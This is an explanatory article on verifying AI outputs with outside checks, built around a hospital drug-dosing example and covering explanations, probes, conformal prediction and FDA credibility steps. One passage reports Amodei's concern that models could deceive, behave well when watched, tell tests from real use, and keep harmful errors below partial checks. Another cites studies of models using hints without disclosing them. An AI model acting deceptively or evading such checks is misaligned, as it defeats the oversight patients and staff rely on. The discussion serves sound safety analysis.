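# Checking AI outputs from outside the model: external verification in high-stakes use

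## What it means to verify an AI output from outside

External verification of AI means checking an AI system's output using something outside the system, such as a calculation, a laboratory test, a second program, a trained person, or a tribunal. This is possible because people can often tell whether an answer is right without knowing how anyone arrived at it. The alternative is to decide whether to trust the system based on how it works or how sure it appears to be.

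Suppose a hospital uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, to suggest drug doses, and for one patient the model produces the line "80 mg twice a day". That line is the *output*, meaning whatever the system produces for someone to use. In other settings, the output may be a legal brief, a block of code or a steering command. The model may also produce a confidence score of 94 per cent or a paragraph of reasoning. Both are *internal attributes*, properties of the model itself that someone offers as a reason to trust it. Another example is a pattern that researchers find in the model's internal activity. An *external check* is a procedure outside the model that examines the output and accepts or rejects it. The *checker* is whatever carries out the procedure, such as a pharmacist or a program with a table of dose limits, and the *verdict* is the checker's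 report on what it received.

The *context of use* is the specific task, users, population, setting and consequences for which people will rely on the output. For example, the patients may be adults on a general ward whose nurse will give the drug within the hour. Context matters because AI performance can change sharply between tasks that look alike. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment in which AI helped consultants on many tasks. On one complex managerial problem, however, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission to rely on AI should be granted for a particular use, not for a model in general. They add that a system can be opaque inside and still be open to outside checking for a narrow use, though how much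 internal attributes should count alongside such checks is disputed.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010) gives an explanation drafted in the 1990s for the NASA facility that verifies and validates the agency's software. In that explanation, verification means checking whether the software meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification captures what the customer needs. The US standards agency NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, takes its definition of validation from the 2015 edition of the quality standard ISO 9000, which defines it as confirmation by objective evidence that a product meets the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". (ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced that edition.) The NASA wording emphasizes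 the requirement and the ISO wording emphasizes the evidence, but under either a validator has to know what the product is for.

In the ward example, suppose the drug's label sets each dose at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, twice a day, but only once a day for patients whose kidneys work poorly. The hospital writes a requirement that mentions only weight. For an 80 kg patient, a program multiplies 1 by 80 and passes "80 mg twice a day". If the patient's kidneys are failing, this is double the right daily amount, even though the program's arithmetic is correct. The program verified the dose against a requirement that nobody had validated. In a reply to a reader, the engineer who wrote the NASA explanation attributed most software-related accidents to this kind of failure, in which software does the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have foreseen. The reply gives no figures,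 so this is only an experienced engineer's judgement.

Writing the requirement is also harder than it looks, for both people and models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that the research that finds checking easier than producing compares the two *against a given standard*. Someone who has to write the standard starts from scratch, like the person producing the answer. A model that can recognise an acceptable answer may still leave some out when asked to list them all.

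### Why checking can be easier than finding

One way to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 is to try the primes in order. Twenty-two of them fail before 83 divides it exactly. If someone proposes the answer 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. The difference becomes enormous with larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together, where finding the pair is practically impossible but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

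The multiplication also works the same way whether the factors came from a clerk, a lucky guess or a model that nobody understands. This is why checks of this sort suit opaque systems so well.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI models, observes that any method of checking is also a method of finding, since one can propose candidates one after another and check each. The extra work in finding an answer is therefore the search. Computer scientists call the question of whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search P versus NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, phrases it as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of an algebraic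 analogue, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says was long considered a warm-up for the real thing. P versus NP itself remains open.

The claim that an answer is hard to find is often an assumption that can turn out to be wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such weaknesses can expose secrets, but they matter much less for checking answers. Even if factoring became easy, multiplying 83 by 97 would still confirm that they are factors of 8,051.

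Checks that take little effort can make even a poor model useful. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Avery, working alone, is right 80 per cent of the time. If Avery can tell perfectly whether each AI answer is correct, Avery can keep the correct answers and label the remaining images unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. Blake, who is right half the time alone, rises to 55 per cent. The gains are small, and they depend on a perfect check that takes almost no effort. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that when a check is only an approximate judgement of quality, selecting the outputs that pass raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any one of them is correct.

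Many checks are also conclusive in only one direction. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that claims a maze has a way out and draws the path. If a person traces the path and finds that it runs through a wall, they have refuted that path but still don't know whether another exists. Similarly, if a model says that 8,051 is 81 × 99, multiplying gives 8,019, which refutes the answer but doesn't show whether 8,051 can be factored. In software security, no single demonstration can prove that a program has no flaws, although a working break-in proves that it has one.

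Small changes to the question can remove the advantage. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a drawn path to one exit barely helps, because the person still has to work out the distance to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would benefit again if the model drew the shortest path to all three.

### Where checking costs as much as the work

For much ordinary work, no check is much quicker than doing the task itself. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives translation as an example, because a checker more or less has to translate a paragraph to be sure that its translation is right. Another example is a model that goes through a million PDF files, finds a particular table in each (sometimes text, sometimes a blurry image) and copies out the number in row 2, column 3. To check one number, a person has to open the file, find the table and read the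 number, which is the whole job. Checking 200 files gives an estimate of the error rate but doesn't show which of the other 999,800 numbers are wrong.

Checking expert work often takes as much expertise as doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses scientists who hand research tasks to AI agents, notes that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. Researchers spend less time producing work but more time checking it, so their total labour shrinks very little. The paper predicts that most errors will enter at the checking stage, when a tired researcher approves a plausible output after only a quick look.

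Checking an output sometimes takes more work than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a scientific hypothesis which takes a minute to propose may take years to test. Forecasts about people are even harder to check. When a model predicts that a prisoner will not reoffend, the parole board has to decide long before anyone can know whether the prediction was right. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether the estimated risk was sound, since chance plays a part. If the board keeps the prisoner inside on the model's advice, nobody finds out what the prisoner would have done if released.

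Preparation can make outputs easier to check. Wei's examples are competition mathematics, where a checker with an answer key only has to compare answers, and programming, where a checker with a thorough set of tests only has to run them. Somebody has to write the key and the tests from scratch, which is the kind of work *Judging Is Not Enumerating* warns about. That effort is worthwhile when many outputs will face the same check, but rarely when there is only one.

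### Verifiability is a relation

Whether an output can be verified depends on more than the output itself, as the dose example shows.

A ward pharmacist checks a label for "80 mg twice a day" against the patient's record, which gives a weight of 80 kg and a blood test from yesterday that shows poor kidney function. The pharmacist rejects the dose in under a minute. A second pharmacist, with the same training, joins by telephone and has the same label but no record. The second pharmacist could reject 8,000 mg as absurd but can't tell whether 80 mg should be given once or twice a day, so the only honest verdict is "cannot tell". If the hospital's form has boxes only for accept and reject, the second pharmacist will tick one anyway, and the hospital will record a guess as a check.

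The caller could check exactly the same output if it were used in a different context. If the line is meant for a training handout, as the dose for an imaginary 80 kg adult with healthy kidneys, the label is all anyone needs to check it, and the caller can confirm the dose as well as the pharmacist on the ward can.

Psychologists reached a similar view while studying how groups solve problems. Fok and Weld draw on work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who listed four conditions for one group member to demonstrate a right answer to the others. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show it. The caller lacks the information, a relative of the patient would probably not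 recognise a right answer even with the record open, and a pharmacist with forty orders to clear before noon may lack the time.

Recent mathematics provides a purer example. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a long-standing worry in number theory, do not exist. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) that the original proof was eight pages long, that mathematicians soon cut it to five, and that an expert can check those in a few hours. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. No human will read that many lines, but a program can. The same program cannot check the five-page proof, which is in ordinary mathematical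 prose, until someone translates it into Lean.

### Formal, empirical and institutional checkers

Konrad and colleagues sort checkers into three classes: formal, empirical and institutional (their term is "social-normative"). A formal checker, such as a proof assistant or the rules of a game, gives a decisive verdict within a system of exact rules. An empirical checker, such as a clinical trial or a record of crashes, uses observations of what happens to give a probabilistic verdict. An institutional checker, such as a licensing board, an appeal panel or a court, judges whether a decision about someone's rights or opportunities is acceptable under the rules and procedures that govern it.

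Konrad and colleagues classify software tests as empirical, even though they run on a computer and return a clear pass or fail, because a set of tests tries only some cases. A formal checker can determine whether one proof is valid, but formally verifying a large model would mean establishing in advance how it will behave on every input. A 2025 NIST outline for a standard on AI testing describes formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable".

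### Claims about the developer, and proofs of which model ran

In AI policy, "verification" can also mean one party checking another's claims about a system that only the other party controls. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes this from checking one's own system. In the best-known early treatment, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how AI developers could back up their promises about safety, security, fairness and privacy. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and argument. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, audit trails and secure hardware, but they conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. They focused on developers' conduct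 and the general properties of systems, so a regulator could verify every point they raised and still not know whether a particular patient's dose was right.

Cryptography now offers an exact way to check whether a provider ran the model it named. The provider first publishes a commitment, a sort of fingerprint that ties it to one model. It then returns each output with a proof. Anyone who has the output, the proof and the commitment can confirm that the committed model produced that output from a particular input, without seeing the model or the input. A provider that substituted a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof.

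The method is still expensive. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits a system named zkLLM as the first to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers such proofs as a product. It also reports that, for the largest models, the added computing time and cost are orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

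Proofs that took less computation would be useful to the hospital. If its staff had tested one version of the dosing model, a proof could show that this version, and not a later one, produced an answer. It would not show whether the answer was correct. The model could run exactly as built and still recommend 80 mg twice a day, too high a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the proof would be valid.

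## Deciding how much weight to give evidence from inside the model

A hospital deciding whether to let its staff use the dosing model may have two kinds of evidence. One comes from outside checks, such as a pharmacist's verdicts on several hundred past doses. The other comes from inside the model: the 94 per cent confidence score, the paragraph of reasoning, and perhaps a report from researchers who have traced part of the model's internal activity. Such tracing is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and some people think nobody should use AI in sensitive work until it has succeeded.

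### The open-box argument

Konrad and colleagues accept part of that view. Their "open-box principle" holds that evidence about a model's mechanisms matters for deployment, because it can expose failures that tests miss and can separate real competence from a lucky correlation. The "open-box fallacy" is to go further and make such evidence the deciding condition. If someone can check the outputs independently, they argue, nobody has to understand the mechanism. And a model that people understand completely may still be unfit for use, because nobody has fixed what it is for, nobody watches it after release, or the people it affects cannot appeal. (They turn these conditions into a metric, Verification Coverage.)

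On the ward, the pharmacist needed only the patient's record to reject a wrong dose. The hospital's weight-only program approved a wrong dose even though the program was fully transparent.

The argument depends on the outputs being checkable, and some are not. Konrad and colleagues would not let a system decide parole alone when nobody can check its forecast in time, though a named person could still use the system as an aid. They accept opacity only where there is another safeguard.

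### The comparison with surgeons

The main argument for relying on external checks without a full account of the model's mechanism is based on how societies treat human experts. A licensing board requires evidence that a surgeon is competent in a defined role, but it does not need a theory of how the surgeon thinks. Once licensed, the surgeon is monitored, can be sued for malpractice and can lose the licence. On this view, demanding a full account of an AI system's mechanism holds it to a different standard from the one people apply to each other.

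A critic can reply that the board assesses surgeons without a theory of cognition because everyone already has a rough idea of how people think. Examiners test a few abilities and infer the rest from long experience of which human abilities go together and how people tend to fail. They do not test whether a candidate would notice that the wrong patient is on the table, but one who knows anatomy and has operated well under supervision for years almost certainly would. Nobody has comparable experience with models, and Konrad and colleagues themselves cite models that recognise letters but cannot reliably count them. This evidence that AI ability is uneven weakens their comparison with surgeons.

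The reply weakens the case for the examination most. Outcome records, liability and the power to withdraw permission carry over better because they don't depend on guesses about untested abilities. Konrad and colleagues also say that their analogy concerns institutions and does not treat AI as a human expert, and they would grant permission only for a specific use. That is a fair answer, but it means the hospital has to test the model on far more of its actual job than a board tests of a surgeon's, and give less weight to success on a neighbouring task. A model's blind spot can also harm more patients than a surgeon's, because a model used in two hundred hospitals can repeat the same error in all of them before any single hospital sees a pattern.

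### The model's stated reasons

The easiest internal attribute to obtain is the model's own account of how it reached an answer. This account may be *unfaithful*, meaning it does not describe the process that produced the answer. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models hints and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

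A model's final decision can also differ from its written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer-care decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. In such cases, a doctor who signs the decision because they agree with the reasoning approves something other than what they agreed with. The model with the smallest gap was no safer, because it committed to an action more readily than the others, and often to the wrong one.

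Whether a model's explanation helps a reader spot mistakes may matter more than whether it is faithful. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. With so few students, the drop may be noise, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

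The rest of the study used small language models as the judges, so it bears on people only indirectly. More accurate models tended to give justifications that were worse at exposing errors. In one model, the justifications got worse at this during a stage of training that tunes answers towards the ones raters prefer. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that the judges had accepted without a justification. With the justification added, the judges caught 71.7 per cent of these before that stage and 60.2 per cent after it, probably because the training had made the wrong answers more fluent. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem or an external fact-check.

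### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld proposed a theory in 2023 that would explain such results. They argued that an explanation helps a person decide to the extent that it lets the person check the answer, and that its faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. In their maze example, a drawn path lets a person check the answer because tracing it takes much less work than solving the maze again.

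The same style of explanation can let a reader verify a model's answer on one task but not on another. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights three admiring phrases, the reader still doesn't know whether the review ends by calling the film terrible.

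Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments, with some papers supplying two. For each result, they checked whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with explanations did better in all five cases where the explanation let them check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three cases, people also beat both baselines when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

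The table fits the theory but doesn't really test it. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, and the tasks differ in much more than their explanations. For example, anyone can confirm the answer to a maze, which isn't true of a forecast of reoffending, a common task among the failures.

The maze result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people. How often people accepted a wrong answer depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Vasconcelos argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. A pharmacist with forty orders to clear before noon may skip a slow check, even if the explanation makes it possible.

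Later experiments mostly support the theory. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles, with 30 per cent of the answers wrong by design. One group had the full article and accepted 71.5 per cent of the answers, another saw three relevant passages from it and accepted 64.7 per cent, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer and accepted 86.5 per cent. Together with each group's overall accuracy, those figures imply that people caught roughly 74 per cent of the wrong answers with the article, 81 per cent with the passages and only 41 per cent with the explanation. The explanation group was the fastest, at 25 seconds per answer against 46 for the full article. The researchers had told the explaining AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, so a more neutral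 explainer might do less harm.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that is harder to weigh. Siemens factory workers looked for defects in electronic products with the help of an AI score, and one group also saw a heatmap of where the AI had located a possible defect. Accuracy, averaged over faulty and faultless products, was 88.6 per cent with the score alone and 96.3 per cent with the heatmap, just above the AI's own 95.6. For radiologists looking for lung lesions, the figures were 79.1 and 83.8 per cent, against 82.2 for the AI. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8 per cent of the AI's wrong calls, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without, so their gain came from following its correct calls more often.

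Fok and Weld's table lists image maps of this kind among the explanations that don't permit checking. But a factory worker with a picture of a faultless product beside the screen can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. A shaded patch of lung lets the user confirm much less. This distinction would reconcile the theory with the results, but it was drawn after the results were known, and if explanations can be reclassified at that point, no result can count against the theory. Anyone relying on the theory should decide beforehand what a user could confirm from the explanation, and then measure how many planted errors users catch.

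*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests asking more broadly whether an explanation carries information about the right answer that the person lacks. In its reanalysis of two earlier studies, explanations helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge the sentiment of a passage, where they already had most of the information the explanations offered. Users seem to distinguish evidence from commentary. In the fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right.

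Requiring a checkable output can reduce performance. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports this for ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Asking for a program that reproduces the examples, instead of just an answer, led to 25 fewer solved puzzles out of 120. However, it also meant that a run could stop once it found a program that fitted the examples. Such a program can still fail on the new case, so passing this check does not guarantee a correct answer.

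### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activity directly instead of relying on the model's own account. A common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside a model to predict something, such as whether a patient's message describes an emergency. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for medical information that a model's answers failed to reflect, then tried to correct the answers using information inside the model.

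Researchers assembled 400 short patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard and 256 did not. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1 per cent. A probe on the same model reached 98.2 per cent on a different measure, AUROC. The researchers then tried four correction methods, the first on another model, Steerling-8B, whose makers built it around labelled medical concepts.

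| Method | What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Switched off the concepts most associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | Set 20 hazard-linked features to their level in correctly flagged cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | Pushed activity at one layer towards the pattern of correct detections | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
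| Truthfulness vector steering | Made a similar push at the next layer, twice as hard | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did more harm than good, and switching off concepts at random had much the same effect (26 corrected, 29 lost). The autoencoder method changed no verdicts, although it found 3,695 features associated with hazards. The figures for the last two methods come from their strongest settings, and at ordinary strength each lost as many detections as it gained. Even the best result left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The table also covers only hazard cases, so a method that made the model flag every case as a hazard would score well.

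Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and report a 53-point gap between what the model "knows" and what it does. The two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure a gap. The 98.2 is the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with no cut-off involved. The 45.1 is the model's sensitivity, which is the share of hazards caught at one particular cut-off. Sensitivity ignores false alarms, so a model that flagged every message would score 100 per cent.

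Their other figures allow a fairer comparison. The best probe classified 96.25 per cent of the 400 cases correctly, which leaves 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 89.6 per cent. Part of the model's low sensitivity came from the scoring. The researchers searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed others such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raises the model's sensitivity to 72.9 per cent. That leaves a real gap of at least 16.7 points, though it is much smaller than 53.

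The probe's performance may not show that the model "knows" about the hazards. The probe was trained on the physicians' labels, so some of the ability to recognise hazards may come from the probe itself. It already reached an AUROC of 96 per cent at the first of the model's 28 layers, before most of the processing, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the wording of the cases. The source of the cases is also a possible confound, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the two sources would label 320 of the 400 cases correctly.

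Konrad and colleagues rely on this study, and in their abstract they describe the 53 points as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", but the number involves no correction. The four failed or partial repairs better support their conclusion that understanding a model does not bring control over it, though these cover only two small models and one task.

Internal signals may still be useful as warnings. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to send doubtful cases to a person. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar split on medical exam questions, where none of 29 steering configurations reliably improved the answers but a probe could help decide when to withhold one. The probe beat five simpler measures of uncertainty, but its AUROC on fresh questions was only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, so a hospital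 could not rely on it alone.

### The case for looking inside

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need models that people can read, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute. The hospital's weight-only program was readable but still wrong. However, anyone who read it alongside the drug label could have seen that it ignored kidney function before it was used on any patient. Tests would have revealed this only if someone had thought to include a patient with poor kidney function. Opaque models also sometimes perform no better than readable ones. Konrad and colleagues cite research finding that COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending, did no better than a simple model with two inputs. When a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, the case for choosing it is strong.

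For photographs and free text, nobody has found a readable model that performs as well as the large opaque ones. Reading a model also does not verify a particular output. Fok and Weld point out that the weights of a large linear model are fully visible but are of little use to someone checking one decision.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes a different argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he warns that training could produce models that deceive people. Outward behaviour would then be poor evidence, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched. He compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Models can sometimes tell tests from real use, which strengthens the concern. As evidence that looking inside can help, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to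 find it. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. However, those teams knew the model had a flaw, whereas a hospital would not know whether there was one to find.

How much a hidden objective matters depends on the check. A pharmacist who compares every dose with the full record will catch a wrong one whatever caused it. A hospital that tested 500 doses in spring and then stopped is assuming that the model behaves in summer as it did in the tests, and a hidden objective could make that assumption false. Partial checks fall in between. A program that compares each dose only with the drug's maximum will catch some accidental errors, but a model with a harmful objective could keep all of its errors below the maximum.

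Konrad and colleagues disagree with Amodei less than their titles suggest. They concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect such objectives, and object only to requiring it for every use. Amodei wrote that it made no sense yet to mandate such inspections, since it was unclear what a law should require.

Some researchers doubt that the inspections will ever work well enough. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the rare cases where danger often lies. They cite a 2020 paper in which saliency maps, a relative of the factory heatmaps, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values. They also note that Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.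 However, they object to only one way of looking inside a model, and they favour studying broader patterns of internal activity.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside its own field. By that standard, the hospital would give a finding weight once someone has shown, on cases with known answers, that it identifies bad outputs the existing checks miss.

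### Trusting the component or limiting the trust

Engineers of aircraft and railways have long had to build safe systems from parts they could not fully trust. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two ways to extend that work to AI. Under the *trustworthiness* perspective, developers try to make the AI component itself reliable through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and examination, and count that reliability as part of the case for safety. Under the *dependability* perspective, they trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that check its behaviour and can step in.

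Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability, although they agree with the open-box argument that understanding the mechanism matters a great deal. For the most critical systems, which must fail less than once in a billion demands, testing cannot provide enough confidence, so engineers also need near-complete knowledge of how the system works. Nobody has that knowledge of a large AI model, so the safety case must rest on parts that people do understand. Konrad and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion with an approach that requires people to understand much less.

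On the ward, the model could propose a dose and a conventional program could compare it with the drug's label and the patient's record. Staff would then need to understand the program thoroughly, but they would need to know very little about how the model works.

This division is harder to maintain when the checking component needs AI too. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, and conventional software does that badly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need some of both perspectives, and they describe a spectrum based on how much the safety case relies on the AI itself being reliable. They later stated their preference more bluntly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), calling the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and urging engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They base that judgement on engineering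 principle, not measurement. Their practical advice holds even if the problem is tractable, because nobody can yet show how reliable the AI component is.

### Making a confidence score usable

The dosing model's score of 94 per cent is itself an output, and it becomes evidence only when someone compares such scores with checked answers. The simplest way is to collect past outputs with scores near 94 per cent and count how many a pharmacist found correct. If only 70 in 100 were correct, the hospital should treat a score of 94 per cent as a 70 per cent chance that the output is correct.

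*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, gives a formal guarantee. Suppose the model chooses between giving a drug once, twice or three times a day, and assigns each option a score, with the three scores adding up to 1. The common "split" version of the method works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerable error rate, α.
2. Collect *n* past cases that played no part in training the model, and have a pharmacist establish the right answer to each.
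3. For each case, calculate *s* = 1 − (the model's score for the right answer). A high *s* means that the model gave the right answer little support.
4. Sort the values of *s* from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value *q*.
5. For a new patient, list every option whose score is at least 1 − *q*.

If α = 0.2 and nine past cases have *s* values of 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83, then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth value is 0.58, so the list includes every option that scores at least 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. If a new patient's scores for once, twice and three times a day are 0.03, 0.94 and 0.03, the list contains only "twice". If they are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, it contains both "once" and "twice", and a pharmacist has to choose. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the list is empty, which is also a reason to call the pharmacist.

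The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, here 80 per cent, if the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which the ten could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's *s* is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight. Whenever it is, the list includes the right answer.

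The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the lists will be long. The same steps would work with the score from a probe. The method needs checked cases, at least 99 of them for a guarantee of 99 per cent. It also needs exchangeability, which fails if, for instance, the past cases came from a general ward and the new patient is in a kidney unit.

Even when the assumption holds, the 80 per cent is an average over patients and over possible sets of past cases. It does not apply separately to the lists with only one option, which staff are most likely to follow without a second look. If half of all patients get such a list, up to 40 per cent of those lists could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. It also does not apply separately to each kind of patient. If one patient in ten has failing kidneys, the lists could omit the right answer for every one of them.

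The 80 kg patient could be one of these, with "twice a day" scoring 0.94 and being the only answer on the list when the right answer is once a day. The hospital can reduce this risk by calibrating separately for patients with poor kidney function, if it has enough checked cases and someone has recognized that kidney function matters here.

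## Fixing the claim, the context and the evidence required

The hospital can test for kidney errors only if someone has first recognised that kidney function matters. That happens before any checking begins, when people write down their claim, name the context of use, list what could go wrong and decide how often they could tolerate each failure. Any mistake they make at this stage carries over into every later check, as it did with the hospital's weight-only program.

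### The FDA's seven steps

A good model for this work is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft procedure from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency wrote it for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't govern a hospital's dosing model, but its steps suit one well:

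1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and every departure from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context.

Model risk in step 3 combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong answer to the question could cause. The draft illustrates them with two invented drugs.

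| | Drug A: monitoring after a dose | Drug B: filling vials |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home? | Do the vials contain the specified volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone decides who stays for 24 hours | The model inspects every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a life-threatening reaction could happen at home | High: a wrong volume could cause medication errors |
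| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA asks companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model. Adding a check can therefore lower the model's influence but not the consequence. For example, a company can't argue that having a pharmacist check doses makes an overdose less serious.

The vial example arguably overstates how much measuring a sample reduces the model's influence. Sampling will catch a fault that affects a whole batch, but it is unlikely to catch isolated errors. If the model misses ten underfilled vials in a batch of 10,000 and staff measure 50 at random, they will find none of the ten about 95 per cent of the time. On the ward, a pharmacist's review lowers the model's influence only if the pharmacist checks the model's output. The draft addresses this by asking companies that keep a person in the loop to evaluate the person and the model together.

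The plan in step 4 covers how the developers built the model and how they will test it. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example by coming from a different clinical trial or health system. The plan must also describe the method used to determine the right answers and how well that method performs. Every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. Riskier uses need stricter acceptance criteria, but the draft doesn't quantify how much stricter.

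If the model falls short at step 7, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or reject the use. The hospital could, for instance, use the model only for patients with healthy kidneys and leave everyone else to the pharmacists.

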